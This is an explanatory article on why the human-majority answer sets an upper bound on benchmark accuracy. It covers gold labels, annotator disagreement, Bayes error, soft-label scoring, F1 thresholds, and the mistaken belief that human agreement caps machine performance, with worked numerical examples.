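# The human-majority answer as an upper bound on benchmark accuracy

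## How benchmark labels and human scores are made

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers, which developers use to measure and compare models. For many benchmarks, several people answer each question, and the makers record the answer most of them gave as the correct one. The makers often also measure how well people do on the same questions, and readers then take this human score as the highest a machine could reach.

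Suppose that 70 of every 100 people call a remark rude and the other 30 do not. A machine that has to guess what a randomly chosen person will say about the remark can be right, on average, at most 70% of the time, which it achieves by always answering "rude". The majority answer is therefore a mathematical upper bound for this remark and this way of scoring. Published human scores seldom equal that bound. They depend on whom the benchmark's makers asked, how many people they asked, and how they handled disagreement.

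### From a sentence pair to a score

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The task is to decide whether, if the first sentence is true, the second is definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction"), or neither ("neutral"). To get the pairs, the researchers showed photo captions, without the photos, to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote one new sentence of each kind for each caption.

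One caption was "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella." A worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" and meant it as neutral, since the costume might not be a fairy's. Four other workers then read the pair and chose a label. Two chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The writer's own label counted too, which gave neutral three of the five votes. Any label with at least three votes won, so the pair went into the corpus as neutral.

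The sentence pair is called an item, each of the five people is an annotator, and the five together are the panel. The winning answer is the gold label, which the benchmark's makers count as correct. A model under test receives the two sentences and returns one of the three labels. It scores one point if its label matches the gold label and zero otherwise, and its accuracy is its total points divided by the number of items. On the umbrella pair, a model that returns "entailment" scores zero, although one of the five annotators gave the same answer.

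Some items never get a gold label. With five votes and three possible labels, an item lacks a majority only when two labels tie at two votes each. This happened to about 2% of the pairs that the SNLI panels checked. Bowman and colleagues marked them with a dash and left them out of both training and testing. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, did the same with 1.8% of the checked pairs in MultiNLI, a successor that draws on ten kinds of speech and writing. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still follows this rule for both collections. Leaving these items out probably raises every human and machine score a little, because they are the ones on which people split most evenly.

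Other researchers settle ties differently. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) had five new annotators label MultiNLI items and gave each tied item whichever of the two labels was more frequent in the development set, the part of a benchmark that researchers use for tuning. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) list other methods, such as letting an expert decide, having the annotators discuss the item, or deleting disputed items. They add that in many studies, researchers do not clearly report which method they used.

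### Vote shares and kinds of disagreement

A panel of five is a small sample of the people who might have answered. An answer's vote share is the fraction of that whole population who would give it for an item. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines it as the probability that one annotator, drawn at random from a stated population, gives that label under stated guidelines and in a stated context. The share may change if the population or the guidelines change. The majority answer is the one with the largest vote share, even if that share is below one half. An item's soft label is its full set of vote shares.

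A panel can miss the majority answer of its population. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MultiNLI items on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second describes her listening to music. The original panel voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding under a parachute, and the second describes the person falling to safety with it. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new vote was 50 to 50, so there was hardly any majority for a panel to find.

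Chance in sampling annotators can produce a reversal like the one in the headphones example. If 7% of a population would say entailment, three or more of five independent annotators will say it about three times in a thousand, so a few such reversals could occur in a development set of 10,000 pairs. The five SNLI votes were also not quite independent, because one came from the sentence's author, who had tried to write a sentence that fit a given label.

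Annotators differ for two broad reasons. The first is label noise, which comes from slips, inattention or misread instructions. In an early batch of their checking work, Bowman and colleagues found that some workers had guessed at random, and deleted the guesses. The second is genuine disagreement, which remains when careful people understand both the item and the instructions. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and another about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. Readers who assume both sentences describe the same boat will call the pair a contradiction, while those who allow for two boats will call it neutral, and neither label is a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. It is impossible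 to tell from a three-to-two vote alone whether noise or genuine disagreement caused the split.

Inter-annotator agreement is the usual summary of all this. In its simplest form it is the rate at which two annotators give the same answer. Two people who flipped coins would also agree half the time on yes/no items, so researchers often correct for chance with a coefficient called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

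Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider a case in which two annotators label 1,000 items, using two equally common labels, and agree on 900. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would accept as good. But if annotators agree on easy items and in effect choose at random on hard ones, as many as 125 of the 900 agreements could be coincidences (at 95% confidence). High agreement across a data set is therefore weak evidence about any single gold label.

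### Four numbers under one name

"Human performance" and "human ceiling" can each refer to any of four quantities. A hypothetical benchmark shows how much they differ. Every item in it is a yes/no question that 70% of the population answers one way and 30% the other, and a panel of five independent annotators sets each gold label by majority vote.

One person's average score is the share of gold labels that a single annotator matches, and it measures how well a typical person of this kind does on the test. On the invented benchmark it is about 63%. WiC's creators reported a score of this sort for their test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023). The annotator has to come from outside the panel. Annotators who helped make the gold labels would score about 75% on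 the invented benchmark, simply because each of them had a vote. The same inflation affects a figure from SNLI, where individual labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time.

Agreement between two people measures how often one person's answer predicts another's, so it needs no gold label. Here it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The human score for SQuAD 1.1, a reading test whose answers are short stretches of a passage, was calculated in a similar way. Its makers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and compared it with the other workers' answers. Tedeschi and colleagues think this method probably understates what people can do.

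A separate panel's majority is the answer a second group reaches by voting, and its score measures how well a group of people can reproduce the gold labels. On the invented benchmark, a second panel of five scores about 73%, ten points more than a person alone, because voting cancels some of the individual departures from the majority. Nangia and Bowman measured human performance this way.

Finally, the best achievable accuracy is the highest expected accuracy that any predictor can reach under a stated scoring rule, given the same input. Statisticians usually work with its complement, the Bayes error, which *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) describes as the lowest expected error any classifier can achieve. On the invented benchmark, the best predictor always gives the population's majority answer (the next section gives the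 proof). It matches the gold label whenever the panel voted for that same answer, which happens about 84% of the time.

A model with 78% on this benchmark would score above three "human" numbers and still below the limit. The limit depends on the scoring rule. If the makers scored each prediction against one randomly drawn annotator, the same perfect predictor would get 70%. It would get 100% if they knew the population's majority answers and used those as gold labels. Inoshita therefore insists on fixing the scoring rule before speaking of a ceiling. Under the random-annotator rule, the lowest achievable error on an item is one minus the largest vote share, and the benchmark's ceiling is one minus the average of these errors.

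Reporting standards have begun to cover how human scores are made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in AI developers' model reports, calls for developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also calls for a brief justification if developers summarize human performance with anything other than a mean or the measure used for the model.

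### Why researchers want a ceiling

Researchers most often measure human performance on a benchmark to see how much room models have left to improve. Nangia and Bowman tested people on GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks, because model scores had risen so fast within a year that it was unclear whether GLUE could still measure progress.

A ceiling also helps people decide when to retire a benchmark. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE* as a harder replacement for GLUE after the best GLUE scores had passed the estimate for non-experts. They chose its tasks partly by human results, excluding tasks that people could not do without long training. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest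 result yet observed. They leave human scores out of the definition because these are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because two models may still differ clearly after both have passed the human level.

Tedeschi and colleagues examine at length claims that a model matches or beats people. Such a claim requires a score from particular people working under comparable conditions, whereas estimating how much models can still improve requires the best achievable accuracy. If the two are confused, a low score from a tired, badly paid panel can make a task look solved when models can still improve, and a mathematical limit can be mistaken for evidence of how well actual people would do. The limit can also help detect overfitting, since a test error below the Bayes error may mean that developers have fitted their model to the test set, as Ishida and colleagues point out.

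### True answers and human judgement

A gold label can record either the correct answer or the answer most of a panel gave. Some questions have an answer that is correct whatever people say. For example, 17 times 24 is 408 even if most of a panel write 398. If the makers of an arithmetic test compute the gold labels, the best achievable accuracy is 100%, and a model can exceed the human score. If they take the labels from a panel, a model that multiplies correctly loses a point wherever the panel's answer is wrong. The ceiling then limits agreement with the panel rather than correctness.

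For other questions, the target is people's judgement itself. *Scruples*, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), collects stories from an internet forum whose members vote on who behaved badly. In one story, the writer closes the door on a salesperson before the visitor can speak, and all seven votes went against the salesperson. Those votes are the evidence for what the community thinks, so no calculation could show the voters to be mistaken about it. Lourie and colleagues define the ideal predictor as one that is given the vote shares for every story but not the answers of particular annotators. Even that predictor will often be wrong on a divisive story, so for such questions the vote share sets a real upper bound on accuracy.

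The makers' instructions can move a task from one kind towards the other. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group had to say whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The third got the same question as the second but with detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time, so the increase came from the guidelines rather than the wording of the question. A written rule also makes it possible to say that an annotator applied it wrongly, which makes little sense for a personal feeling.

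For many tasks, it is hard to say whether a label records a fact or the most common opinion. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suggest that a medical condition presumably has a true label even when the diagnosis is very difficult, so a split among doctors would reflect the limits of their knowledge. Natural language inference is less clear. Bowman and colleagues designed SNLI so that each pair would have a single correct label as far as possible, while Nie and colleagues hold that a model should also predict the spread of human opinion. On the first view, the "neutral" label for the woman with the umbrella is right or wrong because of what the sentences mean, and three votes are some evidence for it. On the second, it is the most popular of three readings.

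## Why the majority answer is the best guess of what people will say

Even when nobody can settle whether a question has a true answer, we can calculate exactly how well a predictor could guess what people will say. The calculation needs very little mathematics.

### The proof

A predictor has to guess how an annotator drawn at random from the population will answer an item. If 70% of the population would give the predicted answer, the guess has a 70% chance of being right. The expected accuracy of a guess is therefore the share of the population that would give that answer. The majority answer has the largest share, so no other guess has higher expected accuracy.

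Guessing at random among several answers does not help either. Write p(a) for the vote share of answer a, and suppose a predictor gives each answer with probability q(a), without knowing what the annotator will say. The two agree with probability

Σ q(a) p(a) ≤ max p(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The left side is a weighted average of the vote shares, and a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it. Nothing here requires the largest share to be above one half. If three answers have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the best predictor is wrong more often than it is right, and still nothing does better.

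The accuracy on a whole benchmark is the mean of the accuracies on its items, and a prediction on one item has no effect on the score for another. The best predictor can therefore treat each item separately:

best achievable accuracy = mean over items of the largest vote share

One minus this number is the Bayes error. For questions with two possible answers, it equals the mean of the smaller vote share. Ishida and colleagues point out that calculating it therefore requires neither a model nor the items themselves. A hospital could work out the limit for a set of diagnoses from its doctors' stated probabilities, without keeping any patient's record. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores, without reading the papers, to estimate the Bayes error for accept-or-reject decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their yearly figures for 2017 to 2023 were between 6.8% and 9.6%. The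 estimates assume that each final decision is in effect random, with the reviewers' scores setting the probability of acceptance.

### Three comments worked through

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of three forum comments is offensive. Everyone in the population says "no" to comment 1. For comment 2, 80% say "no" and 20% "yes", and for comment 3 the split is 60% to 40%. The majority answer is "no" every time, so the best predictor always says "no", and its expected accuracy against a random person is

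(1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 80.0%

The Bayes error is (0 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 3, or 20.0%.

A second randomly chosen person could instead predict by giving their own opinion. They would say "no" to comment 3 with probability 0.6 and "yes" with probability 0.4, so q(a) in the formula above equals p(a), and the chance of a match is the sum of the squared vote shares. For the three comments this gives 1.00, 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, with a mean of 73.3%. This person scores 6.7 points below the best predictor without making a mistake. Someone in the 40% minority on comment 3, for example, reports a sincere opinion that is a poor forecast of other people's.

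The 80.0% is an expected value, so the score on a particular test can be higher. With only three comments, the best predictor has a 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% chance of getting all of them right. Luck matters much less on a larger benchmark. With 1,000 comments of each kind, the standard deviation of the best predictor's score is about 0.7 percentage points, so a score above 82% would be very unusual.

### Scoring against a panel's majority

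Benchmarks more often score a model against a panel's majority answer. Suppose that five fresh people, drawn independently from the same population, set the gold label for each comment. If a share s of the population says "no", the panel's majority is "no" with probability

m = s⁵ + 5s⁴(1 − s) + 10s³(1 − s)²

where the terms cover votes of five to none, four to one and three to two. For comment 2 this is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942, and for comment 3 it is 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.683. Everything else follows from s and m.

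| Who predicts the gold label | Chance of a match | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor (always "no") | m | 100% | 94.2% | 68.3% | 87.5% |
| A second panel of five | m² + (1 − m)² | 100% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 81.9% |
| A single person | sm + (1 − s)(1 − m) | 100% | 76.5% | 53.7% | 76.7% |

The population's majority answer is still the best prediction of which answer will win a vote. With two possible answers, the more popular one is more likely to win. With more than two, suppose another answer wins a particular set of votes. Swapping its votes with the majority answer's gives a set that the majority answer wins, and this set is at least as probable as the original because the majority answer has a larger share of the population. The majority answer therefore wins at least as often as any other.

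The comments, the people and the predictor are the same as before, but the limit has risen from 80.0% to 87.5% because voting exaggerates whatever lead an answer has. With panels of 25, the best predictor would score 94.9%, and its score would approach 100% as the panels grew, provided that no item is exactly tied. A benchmark's makers can therefore raise the limit just by hiring more annotators.

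Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that, for questions of opinion, benchmark makers should score a model against each annotator separately and average the scores, rather than score it against the panel's majority. The average is an unbiased estimate of how often the model agrees with a random member of the population, unlike a score against the panel's majority. The choice of method can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model departs from the majority answer on two comments like comment 3, and another on a single comment like comment 2. Against random people, the first model loses 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 expected points and the second loses 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the first scores higher. Against the majority of a very large panel, the first loses two points and the second only one.

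Resnick and colleagues make an exception where an objective answer exists and a mistake is equally harmful however obvious the item was. Missing a tumour is just as bad for the patient whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have seen it, so they recommend scoring against the biopsy. They prove that without a biopsy, no finite panel size can be relied on to give the score that the true answers would give.

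Their advice has a drawback, because their model of opinion questions treats every label as a valid judgement. If everybody finds comment 1 harmless but one person in ten clicks the wrong button, the highest possible accuracy against a random person's label falls to 90% for that comment. A majority vote of five people would get the label wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting removes both mistakes and minority opinions, so its benefit to a benchmark depends on which is more common.

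### Scoring against the soft label

A benchmark can also keep all the vote shares and ask the model for a probability for each answer. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the answers people chose. Lower is better. If the model gives answer a the probability q(a), its cross-entropy on the item is

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a)

in units called bits. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the vote shares, −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which a model reaches by reporting exactly the shares themselves. To see this, subtract the entropy from the cross-entropy. The difference is Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any number x is at most x − 1, so that Σ p(a) ln (q(a)/p(a)) is at most Σ q(a) − Σ p(a), which is at most zero.

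The entropies of the three comments are 0, 0.722 and 0.971 bits, so the lowest possible cross-entropy on the benchmark is their mean, 0.564 bits. A model that gives "no" a probability of 99% on every comment has the best achievable accuracy, 80.0%, but its cross-entropy is 1.34 bits. A model that gives "no" a probability of 50% on every comment would have a lower cross-entropy, 1 bit. The first model does worse here because it gives "no" 99% on comment 3, where 40% of people disagree.

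Lourie and colleagues used this measure in *Scruples*, where forum members judge who behaved badly in a story. They describe their ideal predictor, which knows the vote shares, as "ensembling infinite humans together". They estimated its cross-entropy at 0.742 on the test stories, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Their best model in 2020 reached 1.030, and spreading the probability evenly over the five possible verdicts gives 1.609. *Scruples* estimates the limit for models but reports no human score on this measure, because it is hard to get people to state a whole distribution of opinion.

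The lowest possible cross-entropy is above zero only because cross-entropy includes the disagreement among people. If the score were instead the distance between the predicted and actual vote shares, a perfect prediction would score zero on every item, including those that divide people.

### A majority scored against its own votes

Suppose the gold label in the three-comment benchmark is the majority of five annotators' labels. Scoring the human majority against it with the same five labels gives 100%, because this compares the votes with themselves. The score would be 100% even if all five annotators had flipped coins, so it contains no information about the comments or the annotators. A fair test takes the gold labels from five other people, and the five-person majority then scores 81.9%.

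A milder form of the same mistake is to compare each annotator with the majority of their own panel, which inflated the 89.0% figure from SNLI. On the three comments, this gives annotators an average score of 83.9%, compared with 76.7% for an outsider. The winning side's average share of the votes within these panels is also 83.9%. Treating that as the true vote share would set the limit on accuracy against a random person's answer almost four points too high.

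The remedy is to use separate labels for making the prediction and for scoring it. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, has four human judgements for each comparison of two responses. It scores a person by comparing their judgement with the most common judgement among the other three. It scores an automatic judge by comparing its output with each possible group of three people and averaging the results, so both people and automatic judges are scored against three people at a time. Resnick and colleagues randomly split the available labels into one group for predicting and one for scoring, and average the results over as many as 200 splits.

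Inoshita applies the same principle to the limit itself, using half of each item's annotators to estimate it and the other half to score the models. This leaves few annotators in each half. GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, has about 3.4 annotators per text, which leaves little more than two for the estimate.

### The conditions for the bound

The proof relies on four conditions: a fixed population, the same input for people and model, no knowledge of who is answering, and accuracy as the metric. If any of these fails, a model can score above the limit even if the calculations are correct.

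Vote shares apply only to the group of people they were measured in. If 80% of members on a second forum call comment 2 offensive, a predictor that learned from the first forum would be right about it only 20% of the time there. If the makers pooled the two forums in equal numbers, the votes would split evenly and the limit for comment 2 would fall to 50%, although it is 80% within each forum. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms that did well against labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk did worse against labels from other groups. Vote shares can also change with the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had people and language models label the same texts from political science studies, and found that clarifying a vague set of coding rules raised agreement both among the people and between people and models.

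The people whose votes set the limit, the people whose answers serve as test labels, and the model must all see the same input. A model that sees less has a lower limit, because it must give the same answer to items it cannot tell apart. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, calculate this limit for programs that guess which application or website produced an encrypted internet connection. The labels there come from records of the network traffic rather than from votes, but the same reasoning applies. When connections with identical visible features carry different labels, no program restricted to those features can get them all right. On public benchmarks that copy one label onto every connection in a recording, Huang and Yang put the limit between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the benchmark, on a variant of accuracy that gives each class equal weight. In their own data, adding information about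 other connections from the same browsing session raised a similar score from 0.44 to 0.65. A program that scores above the limit for a given set of features must have had access to other information.

A model can also beat the estimated bound when the test labels rest on more information than the votes did. Ishida and colleagues found this in 2022 with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They estimated the Bayes error from about 50 human labels per picture, taken from a separate project called CIFAR-10H. They then grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, for example animals against artefacts. In all four groupings, a Vision Transformer, then a recent kind of image-recognition network, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum.

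Ishida and colleagues first suspected overfitting to the test set, but the network also beat the estimate on newly collected pictures. They then attributed the result to how people had made the labels. The original labels began as the search terms used to find the pictures on the web, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken 32-by-32-pixel images. These annotators were less certain, which raised the estimated error. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H annotators, its error was level with the estimated minimum or slightly above it. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, likewise warn that putting such vote shares directly into the formula can give an unreasonably high Bayes error.

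**The prediction can depend on the item but not on the person drawn.** If the same 20% of members always object to comments like comment 2, a predictor that knows which member is answering can be right every time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that predict each annotator's own label. A model trained on the gold labels can also score above the majority answer, because it can repeat the labels that went against the majority of the population.

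The proof treats items one at a time, which is valid only if the total score is a sum or mean of separate item scores. Resnick and colleagues call such measures "item-separable". Accuracy and cross-entropy are item-separable, but precision (the fraction of a model's "yes" predictions that are correct) and recall (the fraction of actual "yes" cases that the model finds) are not.

### Why F1 can favour the minority answer

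Many benchmarks for rare categories, such as hate speech, report a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the "yes" cases the model finds, FP counts the "no" cases it labels "yes", and FN counts the "yes" cases it misses. The formula does not include correct "no" answers.

On a large benchmark with equal numbers of comments like the three above, scored against random people, always predicting "no" gives the highest possible accuracy, 80.0%, but an F1 of 0 because it finds no "yes" cases. Switching to "yes" on comments like comment 3, where 40% of people answer "yes", gives an average of 0.4 correct "yes" predictions and 0.6 false alarms for every three comments, and misses the 0.2 "yes" answers to comment 2. This raises F1 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.50 but lowers accuracy to 73.3%. Predicting "yes" on comments like comment 2 as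 well lowers F1 to 0.46, and predicting "yes" on everything lowers it to 0.33. The best F1 therefore comes from predicting the minority answer on comments like comment 3 and the majority answer on the other two kinds.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive the general rule that a classifier should say "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is at least half the best achievable F1. The denominator of F1 is the number of "yes" predictions plus the number of actual "yes" cases. One more "yes" prediction, on an item where a share s of people say "yes", adds 2s to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if 2s is greater than the current F1. In the example, half the best F1 is 0.25, which lies between the 20% for comment 2 and the 40% for comment 3. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above one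 half. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-measure*, had already proved that if the true probabilities are known, no classifier can beat a well-chosen threshold on them.

The best answer for one item therefore depends on the rest of the benchmark. Lipton and colleagues consider an item with a 10% chance of being a "yes". If every other item is less likely to be a "yes", the best prediction for this item is "yes". If there are many other items and each has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about two thirds and the threshold for predicting "yes" is about one third. The best prediction for the 10% item is then "no", even though people's opinion of it is the same.

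Huang and Yang's limits are based on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on actual "yes" and actual "no" cases, so rare answers count for more. Always saying "no" to the three kinds of comment gives (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Switching to "yes" on comments like comment 3 gives (75% + 67%) / 2, or about 71%. The best predictor for this measure divides each answer's vote share on an item by how common that answer is overall, and picks the answer with the largest result.

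A published "best possible" F1 is not always a true maximum. For *Scruples*, Lourie and colleagues report 0.707, averaged over the five verdicts, for a predictor that always gives the most likely verdict. They note that this choice is not optimal for every metric but follows common practice. Inoshita calculates a comparable figure for GoEmotions with tuned thresholds and calls it a reference value rather than an upper bound. One ordinary classifier exceeded it when F1 was calculated from the pooled counts for all emotions.

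## Agreement between people as a supposed limit on machines

Researchers have long used a simpler figure as the ceiling, the rate at which two annotators agree with each other, but a machine can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. On the invented benchmark where every question splits people 70 to 30, two people agree 58% of the time, while a predictor that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The supposed ceiling has nevertheless influenced which data sets researchers built and when they stopped collecting labels, and the same comparison is now common for AI systems that grade other AI systems.

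### From word senses to tweets

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, wanted to know how well their programs chose between the meanings of a word, such as the legal and grammatical meanings of "sentence". For a lower bound, they used a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common meaning. It was right about 75% of the time for ambiguous words. For an upper bound, they looked at how often human judges agree. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people had sorted sentences by the meaning of a noun and agreed only 68% of the time, below the lower bound.

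Gale and colleagues concluded that such judgements would make it hard to show that a program was any good, not that no machine could do better than 68%. They looked for an easier task. Five judges (the three researchers and two colleagues) read 82 pairs of lines containing the same word and said whether it had the same meaning in both. On average, a judge matched the majority opinion 96.8% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had a vote in that majority.

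Their upper bound was thus a limit on "our ability to measure performance". Suppose that one person labels each question on the 70/30 benchmark, and that one model gives the majority answer five percentage points more often than another. The first model's expected score is only two points higher, because the majority answer matches the label with probability 0.7 and the minority answer with probability 0.3. Disagreement shrinks the score differences between systems, so a test needs more items to detect them, but it does not prevent a system from scoring above the agreement rate.

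Later writers often dropped the qualification. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six statements of the claim. In two of these, Resnik and Lin still refer to the ability to measure performance, while Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim treat average agreement as an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier". Lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts call this "the conventional view".

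The claim helped to justify at least one widely used data set. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen built *SimLex-999* (2014), a list of word pairs that people rated for similarity, partly because programs had already reached the level of human agreement on older lists. On the new list, the average correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.67. The best programs of the time scored well below that, which seemed to leave plenty of room for progress.

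The older lists may have had room left too. Suppose that each rating is a shared value plus some noise of the annotator's own. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.67, a program that reproduced the shared values exactly would correlate with a single annotator at √0.67, or 0.82, and with the average of many annotators at close to 1. (This holds for ordinary correlation. SimLex-999 uses rank correlation, for which it is only approximate.)

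Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made the claim their main hypothesis and tested it on a large scale. Annotators labelled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, and gave about 15% of the tweets a second label. The researchers measured both the annotators and their classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, but it also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains. They also included some earlier collections, such as Italian Facebook comments. These are some of their results:

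| Data set | Agreement between annotators (alpha) | Classifier's best alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| English tweets | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish tweets | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Slovenian tweets | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian tweets | 0.367 | 0.378 |

The Polish and Slovenian classifiers improved as the researchers added labels, then levelled off just below annotator agreement. Mozetič and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis and advised against labelling more tweets once a classifier gets that close. However, the classifiers exceeded annotator agreement on the Bulgarian tweets, the German tweets and a collection about Dow Jones stocks. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers also exceeded it on a version of F1.

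Mozetič and colleagues responded that agreement below 0.4, as in Bulgarian and German, is too low to indicate how hard the task is, and that too few of the stock tweets had two labels for a reliable estimate. They may well be right about the quality of the labels, but a true upper bound would hold at every level of agreement. The levelling off could also have occurred because all six of their classifiers used older, fairly similar methods that may have learned as much as they could.

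### Twenty systems above the limit

A year later, Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim and for exceptions to it. Neither they nor a professional literature-search service could find a paper that established it, and none of the papers that asserted it cited a source. To find exceptions, the service searched for papers that mentioned both agreement and F1, and examined about 100 of them by hand. Six papers reported a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median score of these systems was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

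The tasks included recognising medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings from real trials. In the lie-detection task, annotators agreed barely more than by chance, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.20, and a decision tree, a simple kind of program, did significantly better. Whether a witness lied has a true answer, so disagreement among annotators does not limit a machine that picks up cues they miss.

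The number 20 is not an estimate of how common such cases are, because the search was for exceptions. Many of the comparisons are also between an F1 score and a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this for tasks in which people mark stretches of text, where chance agreement is close to zero and the two measures give about the same value. It can mislead for other tasks. For example, two annotators who agree on 90% of yes/no items with equally common labels have a kappa of 0.8. A system with an F1 of 0.85 would appear to beat them, even though it agrees with each annotator less often than they agree with each other.

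Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the exceptions are not just noise, because systems tended to score higher on tasks with higher agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is weak evidence, since two lists of unrelated random numbers would also correlate if someone kept only the pairs in which the second number was larger. When Boguslav and Cohen included the systems that scored below agreement, the correlation fell to 0.51.

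Belief in a ceiling can also lead engineers to overlook a fault they could fix. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Between 2017 and 2020, the best accuracy on a standard collection rose only from 85.4% to 89.8%. Other researchers conjectured a ceiling near 90%, by analogy with how often experts agree in routine practice.

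Zhu and colleagues suspected the training method instead. Developers had cut each recording into short windows and given every window the label of the whole recording, so some normal stretches were labeled "abnormal". To judge a whole recording, they often averaged the program's results over its windows, which could hide a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to combine the results, and accuracy rose to 99.0%, or about three errors in 276 recordings. Even so, they describe their score of 86.7% on a larger and more varied collection as close to the assumed ceiling set by experts' disagreement on that collection.

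### Two noisy annotators and one model

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to study when a model can exceed agreement. In the simplest one, a single number x describes each item. One could think of it as how favourable a film review is. The values of x follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two simulated annotators each label an item "positive" with probability

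p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and "negative" otherwise. When x is 0, each annotator in effect tosses a coin. When x is 1, each says "positive" 73% of the time, and when x is 3, 95% of the time. Both follow the same curve, but chance decides their answers separately.

Two annotators each label a different half of 1,000 training items, so each item has one label. The researchers fit a logistic regression to the pooled labels. Both annotators then label the same 100 new items, and the model predicts the more probable label for each. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and each annotator. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and 0.35.

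These numbers are close to those calculated from the vote shares. At x = 1, the two annotators agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, while a model that predicts "positive" agrees with each of them 73% of the time. Averaging over the bell curve gives 59% for the annotators and 67.5% for the best possible predictor. The two labels are equally common here, so F1 roughly equals accuracy. The trained model's accuracy was therefore about the best achievable, even though it was given no majority answers.

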